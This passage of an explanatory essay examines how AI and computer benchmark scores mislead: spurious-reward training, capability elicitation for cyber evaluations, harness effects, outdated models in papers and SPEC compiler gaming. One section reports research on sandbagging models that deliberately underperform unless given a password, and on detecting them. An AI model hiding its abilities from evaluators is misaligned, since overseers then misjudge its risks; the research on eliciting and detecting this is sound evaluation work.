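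*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) still attributes the gains to memorised answers, and identifies the parts of the model that seem to retrieve them. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model could also start getting a question right because it had learned to put its answer in a box.

Wu and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help when the model can already do the task. They measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is

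pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. A model that succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@8 of 96%. It can find the answer, though not reliably, and training may only need to make it more consistent.

They trained two models with several kinds of reward. SynLogic, in the table below, is a set of logic puzzles that were very hard for both models.

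| Model and task | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Random rewards | Format rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
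| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Two other surprising results followed a similar pattern. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a single well-chosen problem raised its MATH-500 score to 65.2%, and training it only on its mistakes raised the score to 68.7%. On SynLogic, the model scored 0.8% after the first method and 1.5% after the second.

Chandak and colleagues' criticism of starting scores also applies to this study. Wu and colleagues put Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model. That is higher than its score after training on random rewards, and almost the same as its score after training on one problem. A model that knows many answers but presents them badly would also have a high pass@*k* and a low score on single attempts. The study therefore shows when the surprising gains appear, but not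 whether they come from more reliable reasoning or better-presented answers.

The SynLogic results are much harder to dismiss. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while rewarding the right format left it at 1.5%. The format reward serves as a control because it puts the model through the same training without rewarding correctness. If format were the main obstacle, that training should have helped too.

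## Capability tests that underestimate the model

When a developer wants to show that a model is harmless, the model is in the same position as the untuned competitor in a systems benchmark. Its low score also looks less suspicious than an inflated speed-up. The chips' specifications alone gave readers reason to doubt a 114-fold speed-up, but a harmless model might really score 5% on a hacking test.

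Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite two benchmarks on which later work far exceeded the early scores. On its test suite CyberSecEval 2, Meta originally reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows and 24% on advanced memory corruption, two ways of attacking software. Google's Project Zero then reached 100% and 76% by making straightforward changes to the agent. On the hacking benchmark InterCode-CTF, earlier work had reported at most 40% with GPT-4o. A team that included Petrov and Volkov got 92% from the same model after five weeks of elicitation.

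### What it takes to say that a model can't do something

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes a test on 50 hacking challenges and concludes that the model "currently lacks" the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion applies to everyone who might misuse the model, so the evaluators have to try at least as hard as the attackers considered in the risk assessment would.

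How much elicitation an evaluation needs depends on the attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they have available. Their access to the model also matters, because outsiders can train it further if they steal it or its developer publishes it. Supporting the claim that a beginner with a chat subscription can't do a task with the model therefore takes much less elicitation than supporting the same claim about a government that has stolen it.

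The European Union's code of practice for AI developers contains a similar rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches the abilities of potential misusers. The institute also compared what eight developers had reported about their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as extra attempts, tools and versions of the model that don't refuse requests, though OpenAI's report on GPT-5 didn't specify which evaluations had used some of these methods. The institute found no mention of elicitation by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These five may have done some anyway, but readers can't give a low score much weight without knowing.

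### How METR and AISI look for missed ability

In March 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of that work first. Evaluators start with basic training in following instructions and using tools, and with the best harness available. They then run the model on practice tasks, read through its failures and sort them into three types:

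- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and one easy fix works for almost any task. For example, the harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could introduce mistakes elsewhere.

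Evaluators try to reduce real failures on the practice tasks and accept those that remain in the final test. They must correct every spurious failure, even in the final test, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. This would be cheating in an ordinary benchmark, but it is defensible here because the evaluators want to know the most the model could do, and an error that raises the score makes them more cautious. If excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score, the guidelines treat that as evidence of gaming.

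METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. One of its classifications is now outdated. It listed as a real failure the difficulty of fitting a long task's history into the text a model can take in at once. By 2026 AISI was handling this with a standard feature of its test software, which replaces older history with a summary written by the model. Newer models may also write better summaries. Either way, the failures METR called "real" in 2024 were those that nobody had yet found an easy way to fix.

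AISI's July 2025 protocol treats elicitation as an experiment. Researchers choose a proper baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, run a small pilot and keep test answers from leaking into the material they use to improve the agent. They also record the attempts that didn't help, mainly to avoid duplicated work. The record also shows colleagues how many prompts failed before one succeeded, which makes a lucky result easier to recognise. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and reports no evidence that teams using the protocol find more capability than teams without it.

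### Scores at larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also from AISI, measured how much a larger resource budget raises scores. The researchers tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They allowed each run 5 to 30 million tokens, summarised the history when it grew too long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without.

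| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

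The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because of the budget from which they are measured. The researchers multiplied the budget by ten on FrontierMath but only by about 1.4 on Terminal-Bench. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead measures from 1 million to 10 million tokens and reports a rise of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks. On HealthBench, by contrast, even 600 times the usual budget barely helped. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and 11.7 points is equivalent to less than one and a half problems.

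The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback on whether the model's answers were right, and 8.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker finds out whether a break-in worked. It is less realistic for expert questions, because people who need to ask them usually can't check the answers.

Hacking is also where the extra budget seems to matter most. AISI and the security company Irregular tested recent models with budgets well above the usual ones. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI reports that the models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a test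 that stops much earlier misses capabilities that almost any attacker could afford to use.

A tight token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the leading models' estimated time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

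If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluators have found only a minimum for its ability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no levelling off in the scores of seven models on two simulated networks. In later tests on the simulated company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability. This is better evidence of inability than a low score at one budget, though a better harness might still have raised the limit.

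A larger budget doesn't help with every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that increasing the budget raised scores on the offensive benchmark Cybench but didn't meaningfully improve them on BOTS v1, where agents investigate an attack from security records. On BOTS, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key evidence.

### Models with a known hidden ability

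Evaluators normally can't tell whether they have elicited a model's full ability, because nobody knows what that ability is. Researchers can create a case where they do know by training a model to solve certain tasks only when the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's score with the password. METR's guidelines suggest testing an evaluation procedure on such a model.

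*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that further training on a small number of good worked examples was often enough to recover the ability, sometimes even when all the examples came from a narrow subject area. Training can also teach a model something new, but if examples from one area bring back an ability in others, the model probably had it already. When researchers had no good examples but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. A successful prompt was very hard to find for these models, so an evaluator who had tried only prompts could easily have concluded that the ability wasn't there.

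*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) sets a harder test, using models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. One model gives wrong answers unless it sees a password. Another does the same, but extra training called circuit breaking also makes its internal activity differ when the password is missing. The elicitation method compares a model's internal activity when it is hiding the ability with its activity when it is not. To produce the honest behaviour, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it, which partly restores the ability without any training or examples. They didn't use the password because an evaluator who knew it wouldn't need the method.

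These tests can show that an elicitation method is too weak, but passing them is limited evidence that the method will work elsewhere. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than a model that hides an ability because of its own goals or reasoning. The researchers also tried several promising detection techniques only after learning which models were sandbagging, information that an evaluator with a new model wouldn't have.

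### Outside teams against Palisade's own agents

METR also suggests in its guidelines that another team try to beat the evaluators' score. Petrov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, tried something similar in March 2025 by opening two hacking contests to outside AI teams. Palisade entered its own agents in both.

| Agent | Built by | First contest, 20 challenges | Second contest, 62 challenges |
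|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Outside team | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code with a hacking prompt | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| Aider | Palisade | did not enter | 3 |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |

In the first contest, the outside teams did no better than Palisade's best agent, which was Anthropic's ordinary Claude Code with a suitable prompt. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness. Another outsider also solved 19 challenges after 17 hours of work. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that React&Plan would solve about half the challenges. The contest was too easy to separate the best agents, but it showed that Palisade had underestimated what AI agents could do.

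CAI's lead was much larger in the second contest, where it solved 32% of the challenges and Palisade's agents solved 8%. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's harness wasn't designed to connect to other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. In METR's terms, most of the shortfall was a spurious failure. An evaluator who had run only Palisade's agents would still have reported 8%. The paper doesn't list the model behind every agent, so some of the gap may also come from differences between the models.

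The prize money was only $7,500, a small sum for finding a fourfold underestimate. But the organisers had little control over who took part. They invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted. CAI's developers had contacted the organisers themselves. Without them, the second contest would have had no outside result, and the low scores would have looked like the limit of what AI could do.

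### Ten attempts against plain repetition

Researchers who propose an elicitation method have the opposite incentive, since they want a large gain. Suppose a new method lets a model make ten attempts at each task, and the score rises from 20% to 80%. If every ordinary attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten of them succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The new method is therefore worse than running the model ten times. The proper baseline is the model's performance without the method on the same resource budget.

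The 89% figure is correct only if every task has the same 20% chance of being solved. If the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, repetition adds nothing and the whole gain comes from the new method. Most models fall between these two cases. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solves 34.4% of tasks on average. The formula would predict that it solves 88% of them at least once in five attempts, but it actually solved 52.9%. Researchers have to run the repeated attempts, because the average score isn't enough to predict the result.

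In its budget study, AISI compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. The score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. A new method should therefore beat both approaches, since either could be the stronger baseline.

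Repeated attempts are only useful to someone who can recognise the successful one, as a hacker can when a break-in works. Splitting the budget across repeated attempts raised the HealthBench score from 50.1% to 78.4%, but a patient who received ten different pieces of medical advice wouldn't know which one the grader had preferred.

Repeated attempts probably don't explain the whole rise from 5% to 100% on CyberSecEval 2. Petrov and Volkov don't mention how many attempts the model was allowed for either figure, but even twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would produce at least one success only 64% of the time.

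### One harness for every model or the best for each

Running every model in the same harness removes one difference between them, but the harness may suit some models better than others. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness had no way to recover from errors. The improved harness shortened the history and retried failed commands, and the full harness also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

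| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model comes first in each column. The variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the variance between models, but a high ratio was likely because the researchers chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and chose harnesses that ranged from deliberately basic to elaborate.

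The changes in rank are also weak evidence. If these agents vary between runs as much as the ones Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard deviation is about 2.4 points for the average of two runs on 100 tasks and 3.4 points for the difference between two such averages. The models in each column are at most 5 points apart, so luck could have produced most of the changes. Luck is a much less likely explanation for GLM-5.1's 13-point gain. However, the full harness may have used more compute, because the test limited the number of steps and the time per step, and checking takes extra tokens.

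METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found much less difference between well-built harnesses. METR usually tests models in two general harnesses of its own, and sceptics suspected that the developers' harnesses would do better. METR compared them, giving each model the same number of tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple harness, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of random resamples of the results. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in METR's more complicated harness, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

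In a forum discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter maintained that GPT models generally do better in Codex, and another replied that METR had already tested this. Both could be right. Longer time limits closed Codex's lead on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that its advantage there was mostly speed, and METR's generous budgets would hide such an advantage. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in METR's simple harness and GPT-5 in the complicated one, so using either harness for both models would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

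Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that the choice of harness depends on what evaluators want to compare. To find out which model is better, evaluators need to run the models in the same harness, and the result holds only for that harness. To decide which product to buy, they should have each developer supply its own harness under common rules. Neither ranking can replace the other, because the model that does best in a shared harness may not be part of the best product.

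For a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, the relevant result is the highest score from any harness the evaluators can find or build, because an attacker will use whichever harness works. METR accordingly tells evaluators in its guidelines to use the best-performing version. Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result somewhat through luck, as reporting the best of thirty Java runs did, but here that error makes the evaluators more cautious.

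### When the harness does the work

A harness can be improved so much that the score no longer measures the model's ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, which tests whether an agent can collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and submit the result. But the standard harness was making all the important decisions. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without any language model scored 96.8.

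The scoring program was also faulty because it checked the format of the submission and the agent's own description of it, but not whether the records were correct. Invented records received the same score as correct ones, 0.987 out of 1. The researchers tested seven models on the duplicate-removal task, changing the harness and the scoring separately and together.

| Who makes the decisions | Original scoring | Scoring against the correct records |
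|---|---|---|
| Harness | 0.987 for all seven models | 1.000 for all seven models |
| Model | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

Correcting the scoring alone did not change the ranking, because the harness submitted identical records for every model. The models differed only once they had to make the decisions themselves.

Running the harness without a model would have exposed the problem. Such a run is also a useful baseline in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If a hacking harness already contains a working attack, the agent's success is weak evidence of what the model adds. The harness and model together may still be dangerous, but withholding the model would do little to stop an attacker who already has the harness.

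METR's rule about correcting spurious failures carries the same risk, because an evaluator who fixes too much ends up solving the task. To limit this, METR counts a failure in the model's behaviour as spurious only if an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct it. Under that test, an evaluator could correct a badly formatted command but could not suggest which software flaw to attack.

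A test can also make a model look less able than it is by giving it routine work that the harness could do. When the harness handled the routine steps of ComtradeBench, Llama-3.3-70B and the other models in that test each retrieved about 83% of the records. When Llama-3.3-70B had to write out the cleaned records itself, it submitted nothing usable and scored zero. That score mostly reflects the difficulty of copying out a long list, which a user could do in practice with a few lines of code.

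## Published AI evaluations that test outdated models

Even a well-tuned baseline gives a misleading result if a better system has replaced it. Heiser gives the example of a paper that improves performance by 20% over the best existing system. A later paper claims a 22% gain, but measures it against the same old system. It should have used the first paper's system as the baseline, since that was the best available by then.

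Heiser puts the later paper's real gain at 2%, which is the difference in percentage points between the two papers' figures. If both figures are speed-ups, the later system is 1.7% faster than the earlier one (1.22/1.20 = 1.017). If they are reductions in running time, the later system takes 2.5% less time (0.78/0.80 = 0.975). Link order alone changed the results for perlbench by more than either of these amounts.

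In published AI evaluations, researchers often test a model that newer ones have surpassed and then draw a conclusion about what AI can do. This usually makes current AI look less capable than it is. The related error in computer systems research is to compare a new system with an old baseline, which makes the new system look better than it is.

### How far behind the tested models were

For *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or well-known examples such as ChatGPT. A DeepSeek language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result.

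The study ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, the study subtracted the score of the best model in the paper from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. There was enough information to do this for 12,668 papers.

The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the 7.9 points by which Claude Opus 4.5 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the gap is equivalent to about ten months of progress. Only 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

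Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the gap grew by about 4 points a year, which means the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast as the best models. This linear trend is a poor guide to the gap in later years because the gap fell before rising steeply. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 and early 2026. In 2023 many researchers tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already available, and those two models are 12.63 points apart. The drop in 2024 probably came from researchers switching to GPT-4.

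### How the gap changes with the assumptions

Only 18.4% of the papers with a readable full text state when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also assumed that "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 when a paper gave no version. The table shows how the median changes under different assumptions and across groups of papers.

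| Papers or assumption | Median gap, points |
|---|---|
| Main result | 10.45 |
| Testing on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Testing a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that give a test date | 3.52 |
| Papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version left out | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" taken to mean its best model at the time | 2.21 |
| Journal papers only | 12.63 |
| Preprints only | 2.91 |

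The 3.52 figure doesn't rely on estimated dates, and it amounts to little more than three months of progress. But the papers behind the figure may not be typical, because medical papers give a test date much more often than coding papers do (28% against 5%), and researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully. Among the papers behind the figure, at least a quarter tested the best model available, and at least a quarter tested models that were 12.63 points or more behind.

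Treating "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 made the gap look too large in many cases. Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 papers that used only the name "ChatGPT" in the abstract but identified the model in the full text. That model was better than GPT-3.5 in 119 papers and equivalent in the other 70. But assuming such papers used the best available model is too generous, since 46 of the 75 with tests run after GPT-4o came out in May 2024 used an older model.

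The difference between journals and preprints is also partly due to the assumed test date. Preprints don't wait for peer review, so many probably appear less than 180 days after the tests. For those preprints, the assumed date is too early, so the model is compared with weaker rivals and the gap looks smaller than it was.

The typical paper tested a model that was behind the best one, since the median gap stays above zero under every assumption. The size of that gap is much less certain and could be anywhere from about 2 points to about 15.

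### Conclusions about "AI" in general

Testing an old model would matter less if papers limited their conclusions to that model, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, and that the odds of this rose by 23% a year. The 52.5% figure corrects for mistakes by the language model that read the abstracts, and it is close to the 53.2% in a sample of 231 papers that two people also labelled. Some of these general conclusions may be justified, because the estimate counts them the same whether a paper tested twenty leading models or a single weak one.

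Readers often can't tell what a result covers. Many recent models have a reasoning mode that lets them work through a problem at length before answering, and using it can change their scores considerably. Among papers that tested such models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts report whether reasoning was switched on. Abstracts have little room for settings, so the full-text figure is more worrying. It is based on 524 papers, because Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of only about a quarter of their sample. They propose a checklist to help authors fix these omissions.

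In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers combined a gap of at least 12 points, weak or unreported elicitation, and a general conclusion about AI with no human comparison. The share rises to 36.8% if the last condition requires either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison, rather than both.

The papers' findings may still be correct. If outdated models were the main reason for negative findings about AI, papers with negative conclusions would be expected to test models further behind the best. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Some of the negative findings might still reverse with a newer model, but finding out would require repeating the tests.

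### A medical study with three models from 2024

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly web searches and health websites.

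| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people with chatbots did, and was about as good at choosing the right action.

The tests ran from August to October 2024, but the study appeared in February 2026. GPT-4o was three months old when testing began and almost 21 months old at publication. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites New York Times columnist Kevin Roose's objection that the study covered only three models. By then, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The paper's abstract names the three models, but the University of Oxford's headline, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), refers to AI chatbots in general.

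Roose's objection is weaker for naming conditions than for choosing an action. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add only about 5 percentage points. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the models' conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations, and users often left it out of their final answers. A newer model might ask better questions, but this study can't show whether it would.

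The models alone chose the wrong action 44% of the time, so a better model could have improved the advice considerably. Bean and colleagues concede that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that real users would necessarily benefit. Their results give some support for that doubt, since the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. Repeating the experiment with a current model would show whether users benefit.

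### Why medical trials test older models

The delay in that study is common in medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed and measured the time from the release of the newest model a paper names to the paper's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026.

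Some of this increase is automatic, because a model that gets no more updates is three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached about 33 months. Switching to newer models offset an estimated 56% of the ageing, which was not enough to keep the delay constant.

Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median delay between a model's release and publication was 21 months for trials, compared with 3 months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer delay to the choice of model rather than to slow research. In 62% of the trials, the newest model tested belonged to a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still being updated, trials and other studies had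 almost the same delay.

That argument is weak because the measure leaves out most of the time a trial takes. If a paper names GPT-4, the calculation uses the latest GPT-4 release before publication, whichever version the researchers tested. A two-year trial and a two-week test of GPT-4 would get the same result if they were published in the same quarter. A team that chose GPT-3.5 when it was current could also find that it had been discontinued by the time they published. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of model families that were still receiving updates. The data show that trials test older models, but slow research may be a large part of the reason.

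### Multiplying separate losses

A paper can test an old model and also use a cheap version of it with poor elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such losses might compound on SWE-bench Verified. They start from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and apply nine downgrades, each of which multiplies the score by a fraction, such as 0.90 for reasoning and 0.53 for the harness. The product of all nine is about 0.123, which would reduce the score to 9.9%.

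Multiplying the fractions assumes they are independent, meaning each downgrade removes the same share of the score regardless of the other downgrades. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this simplification. Their fractions for tools and the harness are 0.69 and 0.53, which multiply to 0.37. But a harness helps partly by giving the model tools, so the calculation may count some of the same loss twice.

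They also concede that four of the fractions are confounded because the model changes along with the setting. The harness fraction, for instance, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the loss comes from the weaker model. Six of the nine fractions are estimated from the nearest public comparisons rather than measured directly. The 9.9% therefore illustrates how losses could combine, but it isn't evidence of how much a typical paper underestimates AI. Running Claude Opus 4.6 in the weakest setup would measure the combined effect of the settings directly, and testing an older model in the same setup would show how much the model's age adds.

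### When an older or cheaper model is the right choice

The right model to test depends on the claim. A hospital considering a product needs to know how the model inside that product performs, even if a better one exists. Bean and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it was the model the public was most likely to use, and Llama 3 because developers could download it and build medical products on it. Those reasons were good in 2024 and would have been good even if a stronger model had been available.

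An older model can also be enough to show that AI can do something. If a two-year-old model passes a test, the best current models can probably pass it too, unless they refuse the task. If the old model fails, that is only weak evidence that newer ones would fail too. Researchers who want to measure progress need old models as a baseline and should run them in the same setup as the new ones.

Cost is a harder case. A cheap model lets a small team afford more runs, and the results can be sound as long as the conclusions are about that model. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to compare each paper's model with the best moderately priced one, but they lacked past prices, so the gap they measured doesn't show how often researchers passed over a better model they could have afforded.

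Slow studies also remain useful because without them there may be no independent evidence. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model as better ones appear. The trial would then test models closer to those patients use, but fewer participants would use each one, so the trial would need to be larger to show whether any one model helps.

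## Scores raised by fitting the test: processor benchmarks, coding tasks and chatbot rankings

Fitting a system to a benchmark makes it look more capable than it is, because its score on the benchmark's own tasks rises more than its performance on anything else. Testing an outdated model usually makes AI look less capable than it is. In 2003, critics accused the chip maker Nvidia of adjusting its graphics software to do better on the benchmark 3DMark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

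### A compiler that knew one of the programs

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit group, publishes the SPEC CPU benchmarks as source code. The company running the test chooses the machine and the compiler, so a better compiler can raise the score of the same processor.

In early 2024 SPEC added a notice to more than 2,600 results from the 2017 edition of its processor benchmark. It had ruled that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. SPEC said it would stop publishing results that relied on this optimisation.

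The ruling is based on rule 1.4 of SPEC's run rules (SPEC, 2020), which defines what a published result implies. Any method used to speed up the benchmark programs must also produce correct code for programs outside the benchmark and make them faster. The vendor must document and support the method, and recommend it for a specified class of programs wider than the benchmark. Compiler developers may still study xalancbmk for ideas, as long as other programs benefit too. SPEC concedes that it is sometimes hard to separate optimizations that benefit other programs from those that only help the benchmark.

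The rules for the 2026 edition forbid "benchmark specials", which ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* describes as methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they don't reasonably apply to independently written code. That definition suggests testing a method by compiling other programs that do a similar job and checking whether they speed up.

To prevent testers from tuning each program separately, SPEC already required them to compile all the programs with a common set of optimisations for a "base" score. That rule couldn't prevent the problem, because the special treatment was inside the compiler, not in the settings testers chose.

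The number of marked results is large because many manufacturers used the same compiler. SPEC publishes results for whole computers, with one system per result, so a single optimisation affected the scores of many servers. Tom's Hardware gives the affected compiler versions as 2022.0 to 2023.0. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) describes a spot check of about 100 records, in which results from the later version 2023.2.3 had no notice.

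### How much the optimisation added

The news site Phoronix estimated that the optimisation could add 9% to the overall score on SPEC's speed test and about 4% on its rate test, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. The speed test measures how quickly a machine finishes one copy of each program, and the rate test measures how much work it completes when running many copies at once.

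Two results published by SPEC allow a rough check of the rate figure. One, which has since been marked, is for a server with two Intel Xeon Gold 6326 chips (SPEC, 2023). The other is for the same server model with one such chip and later software (SPEC, 2024).

| Program | Two chips, marked result | One chip, later software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench | 190 | 91.5 | 2.08 |
| gcc | 227 | 112 | 2.03 |
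| x264 | 551 | 271 | 2.03 |
| xalancbmk | 449 | 162 | 2.77 |
| Overall score, ten programs | 282 | 135 | 2.09 |

Two chips should do about twice the work of one. On the nine programs other than xalancbmk, the two-chip score was between 1.96 and 2.09 times the one-chip score, averaging 2.03. On xalancbmk it was 2.77 times, so the marked score was about 37% higher than expected from the other programs (2.77/2.03 = 1.37). The overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs, so a 37% gain on one of them raises it by about 3% (1.37^(1/10) = 1.032). Other software changes may account for some of this gain, but the result is close to Phoronix's 4%.

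For the optimisation to add 9% on the speed test, xalancbmk would have to run about 2.4 times as fast, since 1.09¹⁰ = 2.37. The closest comparison on SPEC's pages shows a slightly smaller effect, about 6% overall. Xalancbmk scored 27.0 in a marked result (SPEC, 2023) but only 14.5 on a newer Intel server (SPEC, 2026), although the newer server matched or beat the older one on the first four programs in the suite.

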